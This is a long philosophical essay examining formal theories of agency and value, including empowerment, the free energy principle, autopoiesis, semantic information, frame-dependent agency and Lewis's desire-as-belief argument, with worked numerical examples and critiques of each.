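In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) tries to define an agent without specifying any preferred state. The definition combines curiosity with *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later sense. A person in a room with four open doors to four different places has an empowerment of ln 4, or 1.39, for her next move. If all the doors are locked, her empowerment is 0. An agent that wanted knowledge and control would therefore leave the dark room whatever else it wanted.

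Kapelko hopes to use the definition to detect goals that an AI system has acquired in training against its designers' wishes. By this definition, an agent is a system that minimizes the quantity

*A* = *α* × curiosity + *β* × empowerment + *γ* × any remaining goals,

where the Greek letters are weights. To measure how much agency a given system has, Kapelko would compare the reward function that matches its behaviour with the one that matches an ideal agent's. The smaller the distance between the two, the more agency the system has. The main support for the definition is a table of six aims that would help with almost any goal, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Kapelko judges that curiosity, empowerment or both can account for all six.

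Kapelko admits that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds" and that no one has a precise list of such aims to check it against. The paper's estimate of how rare agents are among all possible functions leaves out the environment and assumes that the three terms are independent, which Kapelko concedes is unlikely in practice. The signs are also a problem, because the paper has the agent minimize *A* although it is supposed to maximize empowerment. Taken literally, with a positive weight, the formula would reward the agent for limiting its own options.

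These faults may be fixable, but somebody would still have to choose the corrected formula's weights. Apart from its third term, which can contain any goal, the formula would also specify little about what an agent wants knowledge and control for.

### Whether everything that lasts has goals

The free energy principle is meant to follow from what it means for a thing to exist as distinct from its surroundings. Its central idea is the Markov blanket, a set of states that separates a thing's inside from its outside. The blanket's sensory states carry influence inwards, and its active states carry it outwards. Once we know the blanket's states, knowing the outside gives us no further information about the inside. *Answering Schrödinger's question* gives the surface of a cell as an example.

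Friston and others derive from this separation, with some further assumptions, that the inside of a thing will look as if it is forming beliefs about the outside, and that the thing's active states will look as if they serve to keep it in its typical condition. According to *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter* (2025), this appearance is almost inevitable for any randomly changing system with a Markov blanket and a stable long-run pattern. *On Bayesian mechanics*, another defence of the theory, argues that essentially all physical systems have such blankets.

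Critics say that this reasoning applies to too many things. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) describes a complaint, known as the "Markov blanket trick", that anyone can redescribe any process as inference by drawing a boundary after the fact. A stone on a beach also lasts, and if it can always be described as expecting to be a stone, that description is no evidence that it has a goal.

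Others say that the mathematics covers too little. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) examined some of the simplest systems to which the principle could apply, and found that the required conditions would be highly unusual in living things. It also found a gap in the derivation, which treats the average of a system's changes as if it were the change in its average state. This criticism concerns the exact theorem, so it is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns a loose use of the idea.

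Defenders have answered both. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) concedes that the principle is almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is no help in throwing a ball but lets a physicist calculate where a particular ball will go. On this view, only specific models built with the principle can be right or wrong. This is a fair defence of the principle as a tool, but it means giving up the idea that the principle itself could reveal which things have goals.

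Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, drop the assumption that a system has a steady long-run pattern, and distinguish several kinds of thing. Inert things have no active states. "Strange" things have active states that affect their internal states only through their senses, as when someone knows where her hand is only by seeing or feeling it. A strange thing appears to infer its own actions as well as the state of the world, and Friston and colleagues attribute apparent agency only to strange things.

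The classification depends on how a thing's parts affect one another, so it does more than redescribe behaviour. It also distinguishes a person from a stone. But a torpedo whose steering circuit detected the rudder's movement only through sensors would seem to meet the same condition, and the navy would still have chosen its target.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) uses active inference in its theory of agency, but denies that having a Markov blanket makes a system alive or an agent. It argues that these mathematical structures become meaningful only after someone has identified a living organisation on other grounds, including how it maintains itself materially.

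## Value as what keeps a system in existence

The proteins in a living cell break down within hours or days, and the cell survives only by replacing them. It also makes the enzymes that do this work. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such continuous self-production *autopoiesis*. A cell that fails to maintain itself soon stops being a cell. A thermostat does not produce itself, and it remains a thermostat even if it fails for years to keep a room at 20 degrees.

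Researchers who start from this difference, as Jonas did, conclude that a self-maintaining system has one goal that nobody gave it, to go on existing. This would explain why 46 degrees is bad for a rat even if its set point has moved there. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) argue that an agent has to keep maintaining itself, so its dealings with the world can go well or badly for its survival, and that this standard comes from its own organisation. Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, but he and Rafiee accept that a reward function is a standard set from outside. They conclude that full autonomy in machines "remains unrealized", and they leave open whether an artificial agent would have to maintain its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

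### Three conditions of agency

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built this idea into a definition of agency. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, describe its three conditions:

1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system starts its own actions, and its surroundings don't merely push it around.
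3. Normativity: the system itself determines the goals or norms that govern what it does.

The first condition, that a system must draw its own boundary, prevents a regress. If an observer had to draw the boundary, we would have to ask who drew the observer's. A bacterium avoids this by building its own membrane. A salmon swimming up a river meets the second condition, that a system must drive its own activity, but a log drifting down the river does not. The torpedo arguably meets it too, since it drives itself, but a factory made its casing and the navy chose its target.

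These conditions exclude the torpedo for good reasons, but they are stated only in words, so two biologists could disagree about whether a given simple chemical system meets them. Making them precise requires defining what it means for a system to continue existing and what contributes to that.

### Information that a system needs

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) offer such a definition in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They wanted to define when information is meaningful to the system that has it, based only on how the system and its environment work now. They therefore rejected two existing approaches. Economists often count information as meaningful if it helps someone reach an assigned goal, as tomorrow's share prices would help a trader, but this makes it meaningful to whoever assigned the goal. Some biologists appeal to evolution instead.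 For example, a frog snaps at small black spots because such spots were usually flies in its ancestors' environment. This approach defines meaning by a system's history and can't cover anything that natural selection didn't shape.

They start with a *viability function*, which measures how far a system still exists. Their preferred one is negative entropy:

viability = −entropy = the sum of *p*(*x*) × log₂ *p*(*x*) over all the system's possible states *x*.

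If a system is certain to be in one particular state, its entropy is 0 and so is its viability. If it is equally likely to be in any of eight states, its entropy is 3 bits and its viability is −3. So viability falls as the system's state becomes less predictable.

The reason for choosing entropy is that there are far more ways of being dead than of being alive. By one estimate, for every arrangement of a bacterium's atoms that makes a living bacterium, there are about 2 to the power of 46 million that don't. Kolchinsky and Wolpert prove that high entropy therefore makes survival unlikely:

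probability of being alive ≤ about (*N* − entropy) / (*N* − *L*),

where the system has 2ᴺ possible states and 2ᴸ of them are living ones. With *N* = 1,000, *L* = 200 and an entropy of 800 bits, the probability is at most about 200/800, or 0.25.

The next step is a kind of imaginary experiment. We break the correlations between the system and its environment, leave everything else as it was, and let both run for a chosen time. Then

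value of information = viability with the correlations − viability with the correlations scrambled.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply this to three cases. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would be no more likely to crumble into dust within a year, so a rock's information about its field is worth almost nothing to it. A hurricane is more like a living thing because it needs a flow of energy from warm sea to cool air. But if we moved hurricanes to other places with warm sea and cool air, they would be in much the same condition an hour later. The third case is a population of birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If we moved each bird to a different forest, many would search in the wrong places and starve within a year, so the birds' information is worth a great deal to them.

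The measure matches the common view that the bird has something at stake in knowing its surroundings, while the rock and the hurricane do not, and it does so without referring to what the bird wants. But the result depends on the time period we choose. The bird's memory is worth nothing over a minute, because no bird starves that quickly, or over a century, because every bird dies with or without it.

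### Meaningful and meaningless bits

Not all of a system's information helps keep it alive. A bird might also remember the colour of every leaf it passed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore scramble only some of the correlations at a time, by treating different states of the environment as if the system couldn't tell them apart. They look for the scrambled version that keeps the least information without changing the system's viability. The amount that remains is the system's *semantic information*. If a system has 1,001 bits of information about its environment, but only the one specifying which of two places has food affects its viability, its semantic information is 1 bit.

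They worked out a fuller example on a computer. An agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. It moves towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one place of it. If it goes too long without eating, it dies, and being dead carries 100 bits of entropy.

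If the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without going anywhere, so it doesn't need to know which of the three it is. We can therefore merge them. That leaves three possibilities with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the information needed to distinguish them is

0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 1.37 bits.

About three fifths of what the agent knows is therefore meaningful to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also tried a second agent that has the same knowledge but moves *away* from the food. After five time steps, the two compare as follows:

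| | Moves towards food | Moves away from food |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the food | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Value of the information | +22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |
| Value per bit of information | +9.5 | −5.9 |

The last row matters because acquiring information takes work, at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. The same work could instead have lowered the agent's entropy by one bit, so a value above 1 means the information was worth acquiring. In real life the gain can be enormous. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and there is time to visit only one, learning which place takes one bit and gains the agent half a million joules on average.

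The signs in the table are more reliable than the sizes. The value of +22.1 depends heavily on the 100 bits that Kolchinsky and Wolpert assigned to being dead, and assigning more bits would have given the same knowledge a higher value.

In this model the agent has all its information at the start, but a real bacterium has to keep measuring its surroundings as it swims. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the information that keeps flowing from environment to system, and define *observation* as the part that affects viability. Suppose a forager's sensor registers the direction of food to the nearest degree, but the forager can only turn left or right. Scrambling the finer detail wouldn't change its chances of survival, so only the information that distinguishes left from right would count as observation.

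### The bacterium that swims the wrong way

The second agent in the table resembles a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. Its information has negative value, because it would live longer if it couldn't tell where the food was. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count allowing for negative value as an advantage of their theory. Philosophers have long held that anything with meaning must be capable of error, and in this theory a system can be in error by a standard that doesn't depend on a user or a designer.

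This is progress on whether a system can fail by its own standard, because the value of information has a different sign for the two bacteria, whereas the steering equation described a torpedo equally well whether it hit or missed.

It is less clear that the mutant is *mistaken* about anything. It knows exactly where the food is, and only its response, moving away, is harmful. An agent that sought food but had false information about the food's location would also do badly. We would say that the mutant has a bad policy and the other agent a false belief, but a negative value alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

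### Existence as a region with a boundary

Negative entropy is a convenient measure of viability, but a system can have low entropy without being alive. If a hard frost killed every bird in a forest and froze each in the same posture, we could predict their states very accurately, so their entropy would be low. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a distribution can have low entropy but still give a low probability to the living states. They also acknowledge that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could turn into something else while its viability, by this measure, stayed high.

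They mention the alternative of listing the living states and measuring the probability of being in one of them. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) develops a geometrical version of this idea, which goes back to the cybernetician Ross Ashby. It represents an organism's condition as a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as energy and temperature. The organism's physiological limits enclose a region of this space. The organism dies when its state reaches the edge of the region and is still moving outwards, after which the equations for its behaviour no longer apply.

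Researchers can then sort starting conditions by whether the organism survives. For example, an animal might die if its energy falls below 2, use 1 unit a day, and be four days' walk from plentiful food. If it starts with 7 units, it arrives with 3 left and recovers. If it starts with 5, it dies on the fourth day. An ordinary analysis of where the system eventually settles would miss this difference, because both animals are heading for the same well-fed state, but the second dies before reaching it.

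This approach adds the limits within which a system can survive, which the theory of set points left out. If a rat's set point moves to 46 degrees, reaching that temperature is a success according to its drive function, but the rat can't live at it. McShaffrey and Beer still have to write the limits into the model, so in one sense the boundary is their choice. But a physiologist can find out by observation which temperatures kill a rat, and would be wrong to put the limit at 60 degrees, whereas no fact about a machine makes the utility an engineer assigns to an outcome right or wrong.

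A boundary around the states in which a system survives doesn't by itself make survival the system's own goal. We could correctly draw such a boundary for a teacup, based on the forces that would shatter it, but the cup does nothing to stay inside it.

### Parts that make one another

According to the organisational account, the cell has closure and the cup lacks it. An enzyme in a cell speeds up a reaction without being used up in it, so it acts as a constraint on the cell's chemistry. But the enzyme eventually breaks down, and other processes in the cell have to replace it. Those processes depend on other constraints, which the cell also makes. The organisation is closed when every constraint of this kind depends on others that the system produces. The system remains open to matter and energy, because it still has to take in food.

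A component's function is then whatever it does to help maintain the organisation it depends on to exist. The heart's function is to pump blood, because the body that builds and feeds the heart depends on circulation. The heart also makes a sound, but the sound doesn't help maintain the body, so making it isn't the heart's function. A hammer, by contrast, has a function only because someone uses it to drive nails.

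*A Matter of Time* gives this account a formal version, using the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's (F, A)-systems. F stands for fabrication, the making of components, and A for assembly, the putting together of components into working machinery. At the core of the model are three processes:

| Process | What it does | What it needs from earlier |
|---|---|---|
| *φ* | Turns materials *A* into components *B* | Machinery *C* |
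| *ψ* | Turns components *B* into machinery *C* | Machinery *E* |
| *θ* | Turns materials *D* into machinery *E* | Machinery *C* |

The dependence is circular because *ψ* needs *E* to make *C*, and *θ* needs an earlier supply of *C* to make *E*. The full model also includes sensing, which turns outside signals into internal ones, and response, which turns internal signals into action. Both need *C*, so the system makes its own means of measuring and acting.

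Time matters because each part both acts and wears out. An enzyme may act in a fraction of a second and last for hours, and the cell has to replace it before too many copies are gone. *A Matter of Time* therefore gives each process a characteristic time and subtracts these times from one another. It requires at least one difference to be positive and another negative, so that the processes don't form a simple chain from fast to slow. As written, this requirement excludes very little. The differences include both the time for *ψ* minus the time for *θ* and the reverse, so any system in which these two times are unequal will pass. The pattern of dependence therefore mostly determines which systems qualify.

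Without sensing and response, the system can still rebuild itself but can't adjust how it deals with its surroundings, so *A Matter of Time* calls it autonomous but not an agent. If we break the loop, earlier products may still affect later reactions, which gives the system a kind of memory, but something outside has to supply the missing machinery. A single chemical reaction has neither memory nor autonomy.

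The thresholds come in a similar order. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints. It is goal-directed if it tends to keep or restore the conditions it needs to survive. It is an agent if it also anticipates what may happen and chooses among possible interactions with its environment accordingly. The organisation itself generates the most primitive goal, which is "to become and remain a viable unity". These conditions needn't evolve one after another, and a system can lose one while keeping others.

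*A Matter of Time* denies that a candle flame is autonomous, even though the flame helps to keep itself going, which might seem to give it a goal. The flame melts the wax it burns and draws in fresh air, but it doesn't make the wick or repair the candle. A virus isn't autonomous on its own either, because it can't reproduce its whole organisation without a host. The account doesn't require carbon or a natural origin. A machine that regenerated all its own constraints and anticipated threats to its survival could count as an agent even if engineers had designed it.

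On this account, the system's present organisation therefore fixes the objective, however that organisation came about. The account needs more evidence than a diagram can provide, because two systems with the same arrows could differ in whether their parts rebuild one another. *A Matter of Time* acknowledges this, and also presents its probabilities as only one way to realise the diagram.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask why ceasing to exist is bad *for the cell*. The cell depends on certain processes to stay in existence, but that doesn't imply that it ought to continue. Defenders can reply that a minimal norm needs nothing more, because the condition the cell has to meet comes from what the cell is and does, not from an outside interest like the navy's in a torpedo. This seems to me enough to show that the cell can fail without an observer, but not that anything matters to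 it in the way that a failed sip of water matters to a thirsty man.

### A law that chooses the goals

Staying alive is at most one goal, and people adopt and abandon many others. Ohmura and colleagues try to explain how a system could set goals for itself. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and what they call agent determinism, in which a law specific to the agent governs its acts. They object to the intentional stance because predicting a system's actions doesn't explain what causes them.

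Their model has a lower level, such as the states and connections of a brain, and a higher level of functions calculated from the lower one. Normally, the higher level can change only if the lower level changes. That makes it hard to see how the higher level could cause anything, because the lower level would already account for everything that happens.

To avoid this, Ohmura and colleagues add a list of equations that the higher-level functions should satisfy. The lower level adjusts itself to reduce any error. Suppose one function doubles a number, *X*(*d*) = 2*d*, another adds an adjustable amount, *Y*(*d*) = *d* + *y*, and the list requires that their order not matter. Adding first gives 2*d* + 2*y*, and doubling first gives 2*d* + *y*, so the error is *y*. If *y* is 3, the lower level reduces it to 0. Now suppose the list changes to require that *X* and *Y* give the same result. With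 *d* = 5 they give 10 and 5 + *y*, so the lower level raises *y* to 5. Changing the list changed the lower level's goal without directly altering *y*.

A separate law, *P*, determines how the list changes. Ohmura and colleagues identify *P* with the "I" that starts an action, and argue that their model meets all three of the 2009 conditions. They place the system's boundary between the two levels, not between the body and the world.

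The mathematics shows how a system can have one rule for pursuing goals and another for changing them, but the formulas allow almost any rule for *P*. A program that switched between the two equations once a week would fit them, and hardly anyone would say it contained an "I". The list also has to be stored somewhere physical, so it is independent of the lower level only because the model's definition of that level excludes the storage.

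Ohmura and colleagues concede that it is "not yet fully clear" how a system determines meaningful goals internally. Their model generates goals but doesn't explain why any of them should matter to the system, which is the problem self-maintenance was meant to solve. The organisational account explains why self-maintenance might matter to a system, but leaves largely unexplained how the system would come to have other goals.

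### Who draws the lines

A theory that promises to find goals in the system itself should not depend too much on an observer's choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the viability function in their framework is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". The scientist also chooses the system's boundary, the timescale, and the initial conditions.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend the viability function in three ways. First, they point out that it applies to every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, while a utility function usually fits only one situation. This makes it less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that viability is a goal of every system, since temperature also applies to every physical system and warmth is not a goal of them all. Second, they argue that an agent usually has to exist to achieve anything else, so viability captures a minimal part of almost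 every utility function. A torpedo is an exception, because it serves the navy's purpose only by destroying itself. Finally, they suggest that the viability function might be derived from how a system and its environment behave together. Such a derivation would be the best defense of the three, but so far it is only a suggestion.

For the other choices, they propose searching for the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that give the most semantic information, which might identify agents automatically. They leave open which measure to maximise. In their results, the agent that approaches food and the one that avoids it both have 1.37 bits of semantic information, so a search based on that amount would rank them equally as agents. A search based on the value of information would favour the agent that approaches food.

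Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take the objection further. They start from the conditions of 2009, but count the pursuit of goals and adaptation to circumstances separately, which makes four. They argue that we can't decide whether a system meets any of the four without first adopting a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices:

- Boundary: someone exploring with a stick can treat it as part of the body or as part of the world. For an artificial agent, moving the boundary from the whole neural network to its last few layers can even change which policy is best.
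- Source of action: a causal model may contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.
- Goals: a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can count as having that goal, and a rock can count as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and isn't if only a change in the rule counts.

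The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical and leaves a formal definition of frames, and a proof, for later work. Its examples show convincingly that descriptions of agency leave room for choice, but not that all the choices are equally good. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, but she has a definite speed in each frame, and physicists know how to translate between frames. We don't yet have similar rules for agency, so we can't say which claims change with the frame and which hold in every sensible one.

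The organisational account also gives a reason to prefer some boundaries over others. A person's body replaces her skin but not her stick, so the boundary at the skin isn't just a convenience. The argument about goals relies on results about behaviour, such as the result that a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. Those results don't show whether a system makes its own parts, because that isn't a question about its outputs. Abel and colleagues could answer that counting only self-made parts is itself a choice of frame. It is, but we make a comparable choice when we say what counts as a river or a disease, and there can still be facts about rivers and diseases.

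In harder cases, self-production doesn't select one boundary. A spider makes its web and would starve without it. Someone with diabetes may rely on an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood sugar and delivers insulin. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat the device as part of the environment, so the environment's information about the person keeps her alive. We could equally well count the device as part of her, which would make the same information internal. This choice changes how much semantic information we assign to her, but not her chances of survival.

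### Dying for something

A more basic objection is that living things often act against their own survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting tears away from its body, so stinging is very harmful when judged by the bee's own viability.

We can reply by treating the colony, rather than the bee, as the system. The sting protects the colony, which also maintains itself by replacing its members. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measures can apply to a whole population, and the bee's information about an intruder probably has positive value for the colony. This is a plausible account of why bees sting. But the goal then belongs to the colony, so the bee has either failed at its own goal or served another system's. The theorist has also moved the system's boundary to get the desired result.

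Human values are harder to explain in terms of survival. People write poems, keep promises to the dead and climb dangerous mountains, and most of this helps nobody stay alive. People have to be alive to do these things, but that doesn't mean poetry is valuable because it keeps the poet alive. If a climber knowingly risks her life to reach a summit, her desire to reach it can't really be a desire to survive.

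Di Paolo, Barandiaran and others reply that habits can maintain themselves, as an organism's body does. Each performance of a habit strengthens the tendency to perform it again, so a habit can have its own conditions of success. A violinist's way of playing might then give her norms that have little to do with food or temperature.

This extends the theory well beyond metabolism, but it admits unwelcome examples such as smoking, which is also a habit that maintains itself. A man who resolves to stop and then lights a cigarette has succeeded by the standard of that habit, though he has failed by the standard of any self-maintaining habits that support his resolution. We can't tell from self-maintenance alone which standard is his own.

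Defenders can claim only that self-maintenance explains where the first and simplest norms came from. This narrower claim is consistent with all these examples and still distinguishes a bacterium from a torpedo, but it leaves most of what people value unexplained. A prisoner on hunger strike knows where the food is and refuses it. If she persists, the theory gives that information negative value for her, as it does for the bacterium that swims away from sugar. The sign of the value therefore doesn't distinguish refusing food for a reason from failing to seek it because of a defect.

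## Value as a judgement about what is good

A prisoner on hunger strike may badly want food but refuse it because she judges that her protest is worth more than a meal. What people want can differ from what they judge to be worth wanting. A formalism that represents only what someone wants, or only what keeps her alive, leaves out that judgement.

The philosopher David Lewis opened "Desire as Belief" (1988) with a case of this kind. Your department has to appoint one of two candidates. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against all your desires, because you believe that appointing him would be good, all things considered. This seems to contradict David Hume's view that only desires move us, while beliefs tell us how to satisfy them.

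Lewis sided with Hume. *Desire as Belief II* (1996) notes that Hume allowed some passions to be calm, so a Humean can say that you voted for an appointment from a calm desire to do what was best. An opponent might agree, but add that this desire is just your belief that the appointment would be good. In that case, the probability you give to something's being good would be enough to represent your judgement that it is worth wanting.

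### The argument against desire as belief

Lewis turned the opponent's view into an equation. Let *P*(*A*) be how probable a person thinks *A* is, and *V*(*A*) how much she wants *A* to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every proposition *A* there must be another proposition, "*A* is good", such that

*V*(*A*) = *P*(*A* is good).

If someone is 0.8 sure that Meane's appointment would be good, she wants it to degree 0.8. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that this claim is interesting only if it is restricted to rational people, because weakness of will is enough to refute it as a claim about people in general.

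Lewis's first refutation involved some difficult algebra. The simpler one, from 1996, runs as follows:

1. A rational person satisfies the equation at all times, whatever she has learned.
2. Learning that *A* is true doesn't change how much she values *A*. (Philosophers call this premise Invariance.)
3. If she learns *A*, Bayes' rule tells her to replace *P*(*A* is good) with *P*(*A* is good, given *A*). By the first premise, this is now *V*(*A*).
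4. By the second premise, *V*(*A*) hasn't changed. So *P*(*A* is good, given *A*) = *P*(*A* is good), which means that *A* and "*A* is good" are independent.
5. But she can learn things that destroy this independence.

Suppose a member of the department is abroad and doesn't know how the vote went. Let *A* be the proposition that Meane got the job. At first she thinks four cases are equally likely, depending on whether he got the job and whether it would be good if he did. Then a colleague she trusts tells her that at least one of these is true: Meane got the job, or it would be good if he did.

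| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| He got the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He got the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He didn't get it, and it would be good if he did | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He didn't get it, and it would not be good if he did | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, the probability that Meane's appointment is good was 1/2, both overall and given that he got the job. After the news, the appointment is good in two of the three remaining cases, so the overall probability is 2/3. He got the job in two of those three cases, and the appointment is good in one of those two, so the probability given that he got the job is still 1/2. By the equation, she now wants Meane's appointment to degree 2/3 but would want it only to degree 1/2 on hearing that it had happened, which contradicts the second premise.

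Learning other information also breaks the equation. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) suppose that the person learns the two propositions are not both true. In the example, the probability that the appointment is good would then be 1/3, but 0 given that he got the job. Hájek and Pettit (2004) argue in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the equation fails even if desire only has to be close or proportional to the probability of goodness, because new information can make the two sides differ widely.

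### What the replies cost

Some critics reject the second premise. Lewis was working in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where *V*(*A*) measures how welcome the news of *A* would be, and nobody welcomes news she already has. If we give certainties a value of zero, the theory requires that

*V*(*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *V*(not *A*) × *P*(not *A*) = 0.

Suppose a patient has a 0.9 chance of surviving an operation. If the news that he survives is worth +10, the news that he dies must be worth −90. By the next morning his chance has risen to 0.99, and the two values are +1 and −99. As his survival becomes certain, the value of the news that he survives falls to zero. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that Invariance is false in the theory Lewis was using. However, Stefánsson (2014) notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies Invariance.

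It may seem odd that survival becomes less good as it becomes more likely. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the scale has moved, while the order of better and worse stays the same. In the example, surviving is better than dying by 100 points on both days. This is a good answer about measurement, but it makes Lewis's equation hard to believe. If a woman learns that lifeguards have rescued her friend, her *V* for the rescue falls to the neutral point, and the equation then implies that she must also become less sure that the rescue was good.

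The simple equation has another fault, unrelated to Invariance. In Bradley and Stefánsson's example, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are nearly certain, say 0.95, that saving Ann would be good, and you find saving both about twice as desirable. The equation then requires an impossible probability of about 1.9 that saving both would be good. By the same reasoning, if six friends were in the water, you could be no more than 1/6 sure that saving any one of them would be good.

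The obvious repair is to allow degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person wants something as much as she expects it to be good:

*V*(*A*) = the sum of *i* × *P*(the world is good to degree *i*, given *A*).

Suppose one survivor makes the world good to degree 1, two make it good to degree 2, and each friend has a one in ten chance of rescue. Saving Ann is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and saving both is worth 2. Broome thought that Humeans and their opponents could both accept this equation. He was right, so the equation can't represent the difference between them. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it follows from Jeffrey's theory once we sort possible worlds by how desirable the person finds them, and "good to degree 2" may then mean only that she wants that world to degree 2.

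Bradley and List keep both the equation and Invariance for a limited range of propositions. They describe each possible world by a pair, a complete set of ordinary facts and a complete set of facts about value, and give it the probability

*P*(world) = *P*(ordinary facts) × *P*(facts about value).

Learning an ordinary fact then never changes anyone's beliefs about value, so the problem doesn't arise. The colleague's message combined ordinary facts with facts about value, and this construction doesn't cover such news. But people do treat ordinary facts as evidence about value. If the department's fairest judge of philosophy voted for Meane, that is some reason to think his appointment would be good, but the product formula rules out treating the vote as evidence. Bradley and List accept that the two kinds of fact may be correlated, and say that Invariance then loses its appeal.

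Hájek and Pettit instead let the meaning of "good" shift. Lewis's thesis assigns each *A* a single proposition, "*A* is good", which stays the same whatever anyone believes. But "I am hungry" expresses different propositions when different people say it, and "good" may work similarly. On a view G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who calls *A* good is saying that she approves of *A*. When the woman abroad hears her colleague's news, her attitudes change, and so may the proposition she expresses by "Meane's appointment is good". The argument then fails, because the proposition whose probability rose to 2/3 need not be the one she now expresses.

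Lewis thought this victory "too easy". If a woman wants a holiday to degree 0.5, the proposition that a fair coin will land heads has the matching probability, but it isn't about whether holidays are good. Anyone who lets the proposition shift must therefore explain what makes it a judgement of value. The subjectivist view also has a problem with disagreement. If you call an appointment good and I deny it, the view implies that we have each described our own attitudes and haven't contradicted each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that speakers usually assume they are alike, so a difference in approval shows that one of them has gone wrong. This is plausible among colleagues who want the same things from a department, but less so among people whose basic concerns differ.

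Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, claims that Lewis begged the question by drawing four independent cases. He derives from Lewis's own assumptions that the probability that *A* is good must equal the probability that something good happens, given *A*. A probability that is already conditional on *A* doesn't change when someone learns *A*. Huw Price had earlier proposed a similar equation, *V*(*A*) = *P*(*A* is good, given *A*), which gives the woman abroad a desire of 1/2 before and after she hears the result. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no fixed proposition can have a probability that always equals a conditional one. Campbell calls that argument separate and disputed, but anyone who adopts his reply has to rebut it.

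Lewis's argument therefore refutes one exact equation between desire and belief, given Invariance and a fixed meaning for "good". It doesn't show that people have no judgements about what is worth wanting. Numbers can easily represent the difference between desire and judgement in a person who isn't fully rational. A smoker might want a cigarette to degree 0.9 but give a probability of only 0.1 to its being good that he has one. These numbers describe his conflict, but they don't show why the probability should count as his standard and the desire as his temptation.

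### Preferences that follow from reasons

In *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024), an agent desires something if its list of beliefs includes "this implies good", and is averse to it if the list includes "this implies bad". Attraction and repulsion are separate, so a smoker can be completely attracted to a cigarette and completely repelled by it, whereas a utility function would give the cigarette a single number. But "good" in this logic means a reward or pleasure for the agent, so the belief is about what the agent will enjoy, not what is worth wanting.

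Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whose theory could distinguish the two civil servants who resigned for different reasons, come closer in *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013). In their theory, only some of an option's properties motivate an agent at any time. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. She likes one option at least as much as another exactly when

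the motivating properties of the first rank at least as high as the motivating properties of the second.

Two conditions lead to this rule, given a technical assumption about which sets of properties can motivate her. First, she must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, if new properties begin to motivate her and neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those options must stay the same.

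Suppose a woman is choosing her supper. Curry is tasty and healthy, salad is only healthy, pie is only tasty, and crackers are neither. She ranks having both properties first, health alone second, taste alone third, and having neither last.

| What motivates her | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Taste and health | Curry, salad, pie, crackers |
| Taste only | Curry and pie equal, then salad and crackers equal |

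After a long day, only taste motivates her, so she now prefers pie to salad. She has learned nothing about either dish, and her weighing relation is unchanged. Expected utility theory would describe her with two different utility functions and would not explain the change.

However, the next morning she may think she should have considered her health. We could represent this by adding a second set, of the properties she thinks *ought* to motivate her. If that set contains both taste and health, choosing the pie was a mistake by her own standard. Adding the set takes one line of mathematics, but we still need to know what puts a property in it, if the set isn't just whatever moves her at a calmer moment.

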